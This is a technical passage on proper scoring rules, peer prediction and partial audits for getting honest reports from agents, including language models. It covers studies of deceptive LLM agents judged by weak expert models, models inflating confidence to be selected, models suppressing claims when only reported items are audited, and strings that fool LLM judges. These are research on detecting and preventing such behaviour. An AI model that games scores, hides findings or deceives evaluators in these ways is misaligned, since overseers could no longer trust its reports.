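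If a common set of questions is impractical, the principal can adjust for difficulty by subtracting an estimate of a typical forecaster's score on each question. Suppose Ann scores −0.20 on questions where others average −0.25, and Ben scores −0.06 where others average −0.05. Ben has the better raw average, but Ann is 0.05 above the average for her questions, while Ben is 0.01 below the average for his. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, ranked systems by a score adjusted this way until March 2026, when it switched to a rescaled version, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

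As with a baseline, the agent must not be able to influence the number subtracted. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) meets this condition by using the score of the median of the previous 11 forecasters, who had already answered. An agent can still raise its average by choosing questions on which the crowd is weak. The adjustment also depends on how accurately difficulty is estimated. If only experts attempt a question, for example, their good scores will make it look easy.

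Some researchers also divide each score by the spread of scores on that question, as *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) does to rank forecasters. This is reasonable for studying old forecasts, but the result would be a bad reward because the spread depends on the outcome. Suppose half of a large crowd reports 0.1 and half reports 0.3. The standard deviation of their scores is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Dividing by it therefore gives scores four times as much weight when the event doesn't happen. By the formula for weighted scores, an agent with a belief of 0.5 would then maximize its expected reward by reporting 0.2.

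Weights that the principal fixes in advance avoid this, and they can also correct for how the principal chose the questions. Suppose a plant has 900 routine parts and 100 doubtful ones, and the principal tests an agent on 50 of each. An unweighted average would give the doubtful parts half the weight, though they are only a tenth of the plant's parts. Counting each routine part 18 times and each doubtful part twice restores the original mix. The agent still does best by reporting honestly, because neither the report nor the outcome affects the weight.

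*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI models on events in simulated worlds, used weights of this kind to check its results. It had drawn equal numbers of questions from different probability bands, although the candidate questions were spread unevenly across them. Reweighting barely changed the ranking of its 24 models. It raised the excess error of a constant 0.5 forecast, meaning its error above that of the true probabilities, from 0.075 to 0.096. The models' average excess error was about 0.14 with or without the weights, so the typical model did worse on these questions than the constant forecast.

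## Scoring reports against other agents' reports

Proper scores and calibration tests both need outcomes, which the principal sometimes never observes. For example, nobody opens most of the parts an auditor calls sound, and no later event shows whether a student graded an essay fairly. But the principal can often have several agents examine the same thing and use peer prediction, which scores one agent's report using another's. Some versions make honest reporting each agent's best strategy as long as the others are honest.

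### Why paying for agreement hides rare faults

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays an agent one point whenever its report matches a peer's. Suppose two auditors separately test the same part. As in the earlier example, a tenth of parts are faulty and each test is right 80 per cent of the time, so a test that indicates a fault is correct with probability 0.308. The chance that the peer's test also indicates a fault is therefore

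$$0.308\times0.8+0.692\times0.2=0.385.$$

If the peer is honest, an auditor whose test finds a fault earns 0.385 points on average by reporting it and 0.615 by calling the part sound. An auditor whose test finds nothing wrong also does best to say "sound". Both auditors therefore call every part sound and agree every time, and the principal learns nothing from their reports.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) that output agreement rewards honesty only if an agent always thinks its peer most likely saw the same thing. For these auditors, that requires a base rate of faults between 20 and 80 per cent. Below 20 per cent, the scheme discourages auditors from reporting the faults they see, although rare faults are often the ones the principal most needs to hear about.

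### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a repair, which they called the peer-prediction method. The principal converts each report into the forecast it implies about the peer's report, then pays the logarithmic score of that forecast. A report of "fault" becomes a forecast of 0.385 that the peer will also report a fault, and a report of "sound" becomes a forecast of 0.216. An auditor who has seen a fault now expects

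$$0.385\ln0.385+0.615\ln0.615=-0.666$$

from reporting it and

$$0.385\ln0.216+0.615\ln0.784=-0.739$$

from denying it. An auditor who has seen nothing wrong expects −0.522 from saying so and −0.587 from inventing a fault. The rare finding is no longer at a disadvantage, because the forecast already allows for the peer probably disagreeing. The auditor doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as it trusts the principal to calculate correctly.

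The proof assumes that the agents and the principal share the same prior: the base rate of faults and the accuracy of the tests. With the principal's forecasts fixed at 0.385 and 0.216, honesty is still best for an auditor who believes the base rate is anywhere between about 5 and 43 per cent. Reporting a fault gives the higher expected score if the auditor thinks the peer will report one with a probability above 0.296. An auditor who believes that only 2 per cent of parts are faulty puts that probability at 0.245 even after seeing a fault, so it reports no fault. One who believes that half the parts are faulty puts it at 0.32 or more whatever its test shows, so it reports every part as faulty.

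Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings and letting agents who hold a different prior report it before they inspect the item. They admit that this won't help when an agent has a separate hint about what its peer will say, like the worker in Prendergast's model of yes men. The principal would then have to ask for the hint as well.

The incentive to do the work is also weak, because the peer whose report is used for scoring is often wrong. An auditor who skips the inspection and always reports "sound" loses only 0.019 points per part on average, so if an inspection costs a dollar, each point has to be worth at least 53 dollars. If the principal could convert the same reports into forecasts of the part's true condition and score those against the truth, the inspection would be worth 0.133 points, seven times as much.

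### When everyone says the same thing

The second assumption, that the peer is honest, causes more trouble. If the peer calls every part sound, saying "sound" scores −0.244 and saying "fault" scores −0.486, so the auditor does best to say "sound" too. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports don't depend on what anyone saw. Honest auditors score −0.560 on average, so always saying "sound" scores higher and also avoids the work of inspecting. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that this is unavoidable when two agents report what they saw of a single item and there are only two possible answers.

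Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, asks each agent for an answer and a forecast of how everyone else will answer. If a share $x_k$ of agents give answer $k$, and the average forecast of that share is $y_k$ (a geometric average), the answer earns

$$\ln\frac{x_k}{y_k}.$$

An answer does well if it is more common than people predicted. A logarithmic score rewards the forecasts.

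Suppose many auditors inspect one part. If it is faulty, 80 per cent of them see a fault, but their average forecast of that share is only about 34 per cent, because even those who see a fault expect most others not to. Reporting "fault" then earns 0.85 points and reporting "sound" earns −1.17. If the part is sound, "fault" earns −0.19 and "sound" earns 0.07. An auditor who has seen a fault gives the part a 0.308 probability of being faulty, so it expects 0.13 points from reporting "fault" and −0.31 from reporting "sound".

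The principal doesn't have to know the base rate, because the forecasts supply that information, but the agents must still share a prior. Prelec's proof also requires an unlimited number of agents, though later versions work with as few as three. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that many organisations will want to collect forecasts, since people find probabilities hard and the forms are cumbersome.

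*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method with questionnaires about brand names and scientific terms, a third of which the researchers had invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. The scoring did not use the researchers' knowledge of which items were invented, but they could use it to check that the method worked.

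In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh avoided forecasts by using several similar items. An agent earns a point if it agrees with its peer about an item that both inspected. It loses a point if its report on a second item matches the peer's report on a third. Agents don't know which items will be used for the reward and which for the penalty.

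Subtracting chance agreement removes the advantage of giving the common answer. If two auditors always report "sound", each gains a point for matching on the same part and loses a point for matching on different parts, for a total of zero. An auditor who has seen a fault and reports "fault" matches an honest peer's report on the same part with probability 0.385 and on a different part with probability 0.26, for an expected score of 0.125. If the auditor reports "sound" instead, the probabilities are 0.615 and 0.74, for an expected score of −0.125.

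| Scheme | Average if all are honest | Average if all say "sound" | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 1 | A base rate from 20 to 80 per cent |
| Log score of the peer's report | −0.56 | −0.24 | A known base rate and accuracy |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 0.03 | 0 | Many agents for each part, with forecasts |
| Shared and separate parts | 0.065 | 0 | At least three similar parts |

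In the figure for the Bayesian Truth Serum, forecasts have half the weight of answers. With equal weights, the whole group's scores always add up to zero, so agents would score no higher on average if they all reported honestly than if they all stayed silent about faults.

### More than two possible answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme can fail when there are more than two answers. Suppose auditors choose between "sound", "worn" and "cracked", and an auditor who sees wear thinks the peer is more likely than usual to report either wear or a crack. Two auditors can then gain by calling every damaged part worn, because they will agree more often.

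Shnayder and colleagues solve this with the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than by chance. "Worn" and "cracked" then count as a match, so the auditors don't need to merge them. The principal only needs to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated. Otherwise, it can split a large set of parts in two, estimate the correlations from the reports on one half, and use them to score the reports on the other.

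Under this scheme, no combination of strategies earns more than honesty, and agents who report without looking earn zero. But an auditor who calls a crack "worn" may lose nothing, which matters if the crack needs urgent repair. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for honesty to be strictly best against an honest peer: no two answers may have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. In the example, "worn" and "cracked" have the same pattern.

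Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in large online courses gave each other on 104 questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme would have suited only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and none of the questions with more than three. Correlated Agreement could distinguish all the grades on roughly half of the questions. These estimates treat the students' grades as honest, since nobody had a better record of what the students really thought.

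### Coordinating on a cheap cue

All these schemes assume that an agent learns about an item only by inspecting it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown object in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that agents can usually observe some things about an item without inspecting it. A student can notice an essay's length without reading it, and an auditor can read a part's serial number without testing the part.

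Suppose both auditors report "fault" for odd serial numbers and "sound" for even ones. Their reports match on every shared part and on half of the pairs of different parts, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays them an average of 0.5. Honest auditors earn 0.065 and have to inspect the parts. The scheme rewards the serial-number strategy because its reports vary from part to part and agree more often than they would by chance, as informative reports do.

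Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme that relies only on agents' reports, without information about how their observations are distributed, can't rule out agents reporting an easy cue instead of the observation the principal wants. For any two kinds of observation that the scheme can elicit, it pays at least as much for one as for the other. If the first is an easy cue and the second is what the principal wants, the agents do at least as well by reporting the cue, and strictly better if the second takes more effort to observe. The argument doesn't apply to the original method of Miller and colleagues, which uses a known distribution, or to Prelec's, which requires an unlimited number of agents.

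Checking some reports against a trusted source changes the agents' incentives. Suppose an auditor would give up 0.02 points to avoid an inspection, and the principal can hire an engineer who always finds the truth. The principal scores the auditor's report against the engineer's, using the same formula. An honest auditor then earns 0.108 points per checked report, and one who uses serial numbers earns nothing. If unchecked reports earn a fixed amount, an auditor does better by working honestly when the principal checks more than 19 per cent of reports, whatever the other auditors do.

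If the principal tries to save money by using peer prediction for the unchecked reports, auditors who coordinate on serial numbers earn 0.5 on each of those reports. Honesty then earns the group more only when the principal checks about 84 per cent of reports. Peer prediction increases the checking required because the checks now have to outweigh what the auditors gain by coordinating. Gao and colleagues show that, for all the schemes of this kind they knew of, adding peer prediction never reduces the amount of checking required.

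This comparison holds peer prediction to a demanding standard, because honesty must pay the group more than every alternative, including ones the agents may never think of. If the principal is content for honesty to be one equilibrium among several, peer prediction may need no checks at all. For some questions, nobody is available to check the reports anyway.

### How likely is coordination?

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people find the uninformative equilibria. In 2014, Gao and colleagues found that participants colluded on uninformative answers, while Faltings and colleagues saw little such collusion. Shnayder and colleagues note that the second study offered many possible answers, which made coordination harder. They also simulated agents who gradually adopt strategies that have earned high rewards, and found honesty considerably more stable under schemes that reward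 it more than other strategies. That result supports Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme over output agreement, but it doesn't resolve the objection about cues that take little effort to observe.

The principal can make collusion harder by choosing each agent's peer at random after the reports are in, as Miller and colleagues suggest, and by shuffling the order of the items. This stops agents from agreeing to report a fault in every third part they see, but they can still coordinate using the serial number, which stays with the part. The principal can prevent that by removing the number, but other features agents could use, such as the length of an essay, are harder to hide.

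Another approach, which Gao and colleagues credit to de Alfaro and colleagues, arranges student graders in layers. Teachers check the top layer, and each lower layer is scored against the layer above it. If the top students have enough reason to be honest, so do the students below them, and honesty is the only equilibrium. A few teacher checks can therefore support many peer comparisons, whereas in the previous scheme agents could ignore rare checks. The proof requires each student to know which layer they are in.

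### Scores that become grades or ranks

Peer prediction gives honest agents the highest expected score, but people often care about something else, such as a letter grade or keeping their job. Suppose an auditor faces an honest peer under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme and loses its contract if its score on a single comparison is negative. An honest auditor gets −1 with probability 0.197, and one that always says "sound" gets −1 with probability 0.192. The second auditor has a lower expected score, but it is slightly less likely to lose its contract and doesn't have to inspect anything.

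Zhang and colleagues look for scoring schemes in which honest reporting gives an agent the best chance of reaching any given score. Honesty is then the best choice for every agent who prefers a higher score to a lower one. A lottery achieves this, as it does in forecasting contests, by turning each score into a chance of winning a prize. As in those contests, luck obscures who did better, but splitting the items into groups and holding a lottery for each group recovers some of the lost precision.

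Enforced Agreement, a scheme for yes-or-no reports, fixes in advance how many of an agent's reports will count as each answer. If the principal expects 26 faults in 100 parts and an auditor reports only 10, the scheme changes 16 of the auditor's "sound" reports to "fault" at random before counting agreements. Hiding faults no longer helps, because the scheme will add them back, probably on the wrong parts. In simulations, the scheme distinguished effort from idleness better than others with the same guarantee, but it doesn't extend to more than two answers.

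### Language models as the go-between

Two written answers can make the same point in different words, so the principal can't simply count matches. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model to measure how much one answer helps to predict another. The agent being scored is the source, its peer is the target, and the model that makes the prediction is the expert. The expert calculates the probability of the target's exact text twice, once after reading the source's answer $A_s$ and once without it. The source earns

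$$\ln P(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln P(A_t).$$

Each agent serves in turn as source and target, and the principal sums the gains over all targets and experts. The expert first sees three earlier questions with the agents' answers, so it can learn how the target tends to write. The answers include the agents' reasoning and typically run 300 to 1,000 words, so most of the score comes from the reasoning and very little from the final answer.

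The score is the logarithmic payment of Miller and colleagues minus what the expert would have scored without the source's report. On average it equals the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. For the two auditors the average is 0.013 points, and it would be zero if both always said "sound".

By the first theorem, when all agents and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. The proof uses the data processing inequality, which implies that an agent can't make its answer more informative by altering it without new information. This covers every strategy that starts from the agent's own answer, but not one that uses a separate cue. If the auditors reported by serial number and the expert had learned to expect it, each auditor would score 0.693 points, over fifty times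 the score for honest reporting.

The second theorem allows priors to differ. If agents and experts come from the same population and there are enough of both, no agent can gain more than a small amount by lying when the rest are honest. The number required depends on how much the priors vary and how many different answers are possible. Suppose the two measures of variation sum to 1, and the principal accepts a gain from lying of up to 0.1 points and a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails. The formula then requires about 720 agents and 720 experts for questions with four options, and nearly 800,000 of each for free text of up to 1,024 characters. Smaller numbers may be enough, but the experiments used a handful of agents, so the theorem can't explain why the method worked there.

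### Training and evaluating models this way

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, using the correct answers only to measure the results. For the training experiment, they first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of the original model then answered questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and the researchers scored the answers using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. They used these scores to build 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, then trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

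This training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It worked better than asking a language model to grade the answers directly, even when the grader had seven billion parameters. The same training had little effect on an undamaged model, so the experiment shows that the method can restore honest behaviour, but not that it can teach a model new truths. Three of the four agents were honest copies of one model, which gave the honest answers an advantage if the score rewards resemblance. The theorems about expected scores don't strictly apply to this training, because the pairs record only which answer scored higher.

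To evaluate models, they compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter expert. The larger models generally scored higher. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50 across subjects, but it was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A principal who relied on the score to choose a model for general-knowledge questions might well choose a less accurate one.

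Weak experts often detected deception better than strong ones. In these tests, honest and deceptive agents were copies of the same model with different instructions. Direct grading did worse than chance when the agents were 5 to 20 times the grader's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the likely answer alone, so the source's answer adds little. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer hurts its prediction more and lowers the source's score more.

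The choice of expert also seems to matter in ways that size doesn't explain. In a separate comparison of experts, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the honest agent the higher score on 81 per cent of questions when the agents had 1.5 billion parameters. A three-billion-parameter version did so on 44 per cent of questions when the agents had seven billion.

### Deceptive majorities and shared mistakes

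The theorems concern one agent lying while the others are honest, but Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive agents in a group of four. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive agent scored worse than the honest ones, but once two of the four were deceptive, the deceptive agents scored better. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest agents still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, an agent that switched from honesty to deception generally lowered its score. A weak expert therefore offers some protection against a deceptive majority, at least when the deceptive agents haven't trained together to exploit it.

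Two tests make it unlikely that the method detects deception simply by measuring resemblance to the majority. One used three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and the other included the model that Wen and colleagues had trained to win human approval. Weaker experts again did better.

Scoring reports against other agents' reports can reward shared mistakes more than accuracy. Honest models are likely to make the same mistakes if they learned from much of the same text. Suppose two auditors use copies of one instrument that is right 80 per cent of the time, so they always agree, and a third auditor is always right. If the expert predicts as well as possible, a report from one of the first two is worth 0.573 points for predicting the other's report, but only 0.073 for predicting the third auditor's. The first two each earn an average of 0.32 points per comparison, while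 the third earns 0.07. The third could raise its score to 0.57 by learning what the other two will report and repeating it, including their mistakes.

This is the same problem as the evaluation simulator's, with other agents in place of the reviewer. Asking more agents doesn't help if they share the error. Using models with different training data should help, but only with errors that come from what the models don't have in common.

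One set of results from Qiu and colleagues suggests that the danger is real. They measured the correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers. It was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter expert, so the larger expert tended to give wrong answers higher scores. They point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no fact are usually low, which is true but doesn't explain a negative correlation. When a seven-billion-parameter model graded the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24, higher than with any of the peer-prediction experts.

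They advise trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. A principal who follows this advice needs to know the answers to some questions, and those questions must resemble the ones it can't check.

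## Partial checks, reviewer errors and the cost of looking

Most principals can learn the truth about some reports, or get a fallible verdict on all of them. A plant manager can pay an engineer to open one part in five, and a company can have one language model judge every answer that another gives. A proper score still works in both cases if the principal adjusts the formula for the unchecked reports or the reviewer's errors.

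### Checking one part in five

Suppose the principal uses the baseline-relative payoff, which is the Brier score of the report minus the Brier score of the baseline. It draws lots so that each reported part has a 0.2 chance of a check. If it checks a part, it pays five times the usual points, and otherwise it pays nothing. For the fifth fault, with a belief of 0.3, an honest report normally earns 0.32 points if the fault is real and loses 0.08 if it isn't. With the lottery these become 1.6 and 0.4, and the auditor expects

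$$0.2\,(0.3\times1.6-0.7\times0.4)=0.04,$$

the same as before. In general, paying $S/a$ with probability $a$ gives $S$ on average, so the honest report remains the best one.

If every part were equally likely to be checked, the auditor would be honest even without dividing the score by the probability of a check. The division matters when the auditor weighs points against something else, such as a charge for each report. With a charge of 0.05, an auditor whose expected payoff had shrunk to a fifth would report only faults with a probability above 0.6, instead of those above about 0.32. The division also lets the principal check boilers half the time and lamps one time in 20 without changing the expected reward for a finding about either. Chen and colleagues used the same division for decisions, and here too every part's probability of a check has to be above zero.

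The drawback is noise. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, give the variance of a payoff $F$ under such audits:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F^2]}{a}-(\mathbb{E}[F])^2.$$

For the auditor's six faults, the expected total stays at 1.92 points, but its standard deviation rises from 0.93 to 2.94 if the faults are independent. The principal therefore needs about ten times as many plants to measure the auditor's skill equally well. In about a quarter of plants, the principal checks none of the six faults.

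Only the first term of the formula grows when checks become rarer, so the variance rises most for a score with an average far from zero. Adding one point to every Brier score changes no incentive, and it adds no variance if the principal checks everything, but it adds a lot under 20 per cent audits. For the fifth fault, the baseline-relative payoff and a Brier score shifted to run from 0 to 1 both have a variance of 0.034 under full checking. The audits raise the first to 0.17 and the second to 2.66. Zhou and colleagues used the shifted score along with other payments. In their two test settings, checking a tenth of the reports made the variance 15 and 30 times as large as full checking did.

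They also tested whether language models exploit a stake in the principal's decision, as Boutilier's forecaster did. Six agents stated how likely their material was to be relevant, and a coordinator used the two most confident. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.22. A Brier score cut the increase to 0.07, but about half of the agents below the cut-off still stated enough confidence to cross it. In a second test, a tool listed the expected payoff of every possible report. Under the Brier score alone, 75 per cent crossed the cut-off, compared with 2 per cent when the principal also deducted the value of being selected.

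### Checking what nobody reported

Even under a proper score, checking only the items an agent reports can make reporting nothing the best policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied models that answer a question and then state how much each part of the input influenced the answer. To check a claim about one part, a tester replaces that part several times and counts how often the answer changes. Because each check requires running the model repeatedly, a tester might check only the parts that the model called important. A Brier penalty can only lower the model's score or leave it unchanged, so the model can avoid any loss by calling every part unimportant, since none of them will then be checked.

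The auditing agent would reason the same way. Under the plain Brier score, with checks only on reported parts, an honest report of the third fault has an expected score of −0.21 if checked, while leaving it out scores 0. If the principal instead checks unreported parts equally often and scores each as a report of the baseline, 0.1, leaving out the third fault has an expected score of −0.57. Reporting it is then better by 0.36, which is its baseline-relative payoff.

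Zhang and colleagues calculated which reports would earn a simulated agent the best score on data from four benchmarks. When a factor's chance of being checked rose in proportion to its stated importance, the agent reported 37 per cent of the influential factors as having no influence. A bonus for each reported factor made it exaggerate the importance of factors that had no influence. When a tenth of the checks were reserved for factors chosen without regard to the report, about 98 per cent of the agent's reports were truthful, and the remaining checks could still go to the boldest claims. Their score didn't divide by the chance of a check. If it had, honesty would have been exactly optimal, as long as the reserved checks gave every factor some chance of being checked.

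Five commercial language models showed the same pattern when a table gave the expected payoff of each available report. They nearly always chose suppression under the first policy and honesty under independent checks. The effect was much weaker without the table, so current models apparently don't infer this incentive well from a description, though repeated feedback pushed them in the predicted direction.

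An auditor who withholds faults already earns less under the baseline-relative payoff, but the principal still has to sample unreported parts to test its baseline and estimate recall. If 4 of 200 parts sampled from 5,000 unreported ones are faulty, the auditor probably missed or withheld about 100 faults.

Checking higher claims more often can work well when the agent wants a high number. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider agents that state their own competence and receive it as a grade. In one scheme, the principal gives 0.6 to anyone who claims 0.6 or less, without a check. It checks a higher claim $t$ with probability $(t-0.6)/t$, and gives a false claimant zero. An agent that falsely claims 0.9 then keeps the 0.9 two times in three, so it gets 0.6 on average, which it could have had without lying. They prove that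 no scheme can improve on schemes of this kind in both the amount of checking and the generosity of the grades, if honest agents must never lose and fines are limited. The proof assumes that a check reveals competence exactly. A short sample of an auditor's work reveals it only roughly, and the versions for noisy checks, which use proper scores, may not be optimal.

### Correcting for a reviewer's errors

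An agent scored on a reviewer's verdicts does best to forecast them, but a principal that knows how often the reviewer errs can change the score so that the agent's best report is its belief again. Let $e_1$ be the chance that she rejects a true finding and $e_0$ the chance that she accepts a false one. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, replace a strictly proper score $S$ with

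$$S^*(r,\text{accept})=\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(r,1)-e_1\,S(r,0)}{1-e_0-e_1},$$
$$S^*(r,\text{reject})=\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(r,0)-e_0\,S(r,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

If the finding is true, she accepts it with probability $1-e_1$. The terms in $S(r,0)$ cancel, and the average is

$$\frac{(1-e_1)(1-e_0)-e_1e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}\,S(r,1)=S(r,1).$$

The same calculation gives $S(r,0)$ if the finding is false. Either way, the agent expects the same score that someone who knew the truth would have given it.

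Suppose a reviewer rejects 30 per cent of true findings and accepts 5 per cent of false ones. Under the Brier score corrected for these errors, a report of 0.7 scores 0.095 if she accepts the finding and −0.521 if she rejects it. If the finding is true, the average is $0.7\times0.095-0.3\times0.521=-0.09$, the same as the ordinary Brier score.

The correction multiplies the gap between the two scores by $1/(1-e_0-e_1)$, which is about 1.5 for this reviewer. For a reviewer who rejects half of the true findings and accepts 40 per cent of the false ones, the factor is 10, and the agent's record is mostly noise. If a reviewer's two error rates add up to 1, her verdicts are unrelated to the truth and no correction can help.

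Another remedy is to correct the approval rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the share of correct answers by subtracting $e_0$ from the share the judge accepted and dividing by $1-e_0-e_1$. If the first reviewer accepts 42 per cent of the auditor's findings, about 57 per cent of all the findings are probably true. The correction gives the principal a better estimate of precision, but an agent rewarded for precision still withholds its doubtful findings.

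### When the error rates are wrong

If the principal uses the wrong error rates, the agent's best report under the corrected score is

$$\frac{q-e_0}{1-e_0-e_1},$$

where $q$ is the true chance of acceptance and the error rates are the ones in the principal's formula. (If the result is above 1 or below 0, the agent reports 1 or 0.) Suppose the principal believes that the reviewer rejects 30 per cent of true findings, but she rejects only 10 per cent. An auditor with a belief of 0.7 then does best to report 0.92. If she rejects half of them, it does best to report 0.48.

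A formula that uses the reviewer's average error rates can still reward misreporting, even when those averages are correct. Suppose she misses 60 per cent of subtle faults and a smaller share of obvious ones. An auditor that is 90 per cent sure of a subtle fault then maximises its expected score by reporting 0.48. It has become an evaluation simulator again, because it knows that her miss rate depends on the kind of fault, which the formula ignores.

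The reviewer's errors may also depend on the report. Suppose she sees the auditor's number, and her chance of accepting a false finding rises from 5 per cent at a report of 0 to 25 per cent at a report of 1. An auditor who believes a finding is true with probability 0.7 now does best to report about 0.80. The principal can avoid this by hiding the number from the reviewer, although a persuasive written argument could also make her more likely to accept a false finding.

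To estimate the rates, the principal needs some findings with known answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one model's estimates for another assumes that the judge errs equally often on both. This is doubtful if the second model has learned to write more convincingly. The test cases also have to include enough failures. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a model to give correct answers in the right format. As it mastered the format, a common measure of the format checker's performance fell from 0.92 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The checker could still recognise badly formatted answers, but the model had almost stopped producing them. They propose keeping a supply of old failures.

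Corrections of this kind have had mixed results in training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a method that corrects only for wrongly rejected answers raised one test result from 20.4 to 31.2 when the rejections depended on format. With real checkers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points. When the wrong verdicts followed the model's own mistakes, the method failed even when given the true error rates. Training judges to resist known tricks cut the average number of false acceptances from 655 to 42, but a new search found strings that still fooled the improved judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

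### Paying an agent to find out more

An auditor that inspects nothing and reports the base rate for every part is honest. It will inspect only if the information raises its expected score enough to justify the effort. With a base rate of 0.1 and a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, one inspection raises the expected score by only 0.015 Brier points.

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) models this choice with a coin. An expert has to forecast whether tomorrow's flip will land heads, and initially thinks every bias is equally likely. Today she may flip the coin as often as she likes, at a cost of $c$ per flip. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, her probability of heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. She stops when the next flip would add less than $c$ to her expected score.

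Each flip moves her belief less than the one before, and it is worth most where $G$, the expected score of an honest report, curves most. Noarov (2020) shows in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* that for a coin with a chance $p$ of heads, she stops after about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,G''(p)}{2c}}$$

flips when $c$ is small. Any rule produces more flips if the principal multiplies all the payments, so a fair comparison has to fix the budget. Neyman and colleagues scale every rule so that an honest report of one half earns nothing on average and an expert with free flips would earn 1 on average. If a flip costs 0.0001, the scaled Brier score buys about 170 flips of a fair coin but only about 100 of one that lands heads a tenth of the time. The logarithmic score buys about 160 of either.

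The expert's average error turns out to be proportional to $c^{1/4}$ times an "incentivization index":

$$\int_0^1\left(\frac{x(1-x)}{G''(x)}\right)^{1/4}dx.$$

A lower index is better. It is 0.279 for the Brier score, 0.260 for the logarithmic score and 0.253 for the best possible rule, whose $G''(x)$ is proportional to $x^{1/5}/(1-x)^{7/5}$ for $x$ above one half and is symmetric about one half. The best rule reduces the error by about a tenth compared with the Brier score. To get the same reduction with the Brier score, the principal would have to raise all payments by about half. Halving the error would take 16 times the payments under any rule.

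A different rule is best when the agent chooses only whether to make one particular inspection. If payments must stay between 0 and 1, a V-shaped $G$ with its point at the baseline gives the strongest incentive. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, trace this result to earlier work on agents who don't mind risk. With a baseline of 0.1, the payments are:

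| Report | Part is faulty | Part is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Exactly 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Below 0.1 | 0 | 0.56 |

The inspection that added 0.015 points under the Brier score now adds 0.06, so the auditor will inspect at up to four times the cost. But the principal learns only whether the auditor's belief is above or below the baseline, because reports on the same side of it, such as 0.3 and 0.95, earn the same. Mixing three parts of this score with one part Brier makes honest reporting strictly optimal again, and the inspection still adds 0.049 points.

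### Agents that dislike risk

Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who earns $100\,[1-(r-x)^2]$, where $r$ is the chance of success she reports and $x$ is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. If she believes the chance is 0.75 and reports it, she gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which she expects to average 81.25. If she reports 0.5, she gets 75 for certain, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer.

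They model risk aversion with the utility function $-e^{-\theta m}$, where $m$ is the payment and a larger $\theta$ means more aversion to risk. If the maximum payment is 1 and $\theta$ is 2, the analyst would accept a sure 0.28 in place of an even chance of the maximum or nothing. Under the Brier score, she would report about 0.64 instead of her true belief of 0.75.

If the principal knows $\theta$, it can bend the payments to compensate. Let $L$ be the squared error of the report and pay

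$$m=-\frac1\theta\ln\!\bigl(e^{-\theta}+(1-e^{-\theta})L\bigr).$$

This pays 1 for a perfect report and 0 for a completely wrong one. The analyst's utility is then a constant minus a multiple of $L$, so she minimises her expected squared error by reporting 0.75. Liu and Saona characterise all the rules that work for a given $\theta$ and identify those that give the strongest incentive to investigate, which again have a sharp point at the baseline.

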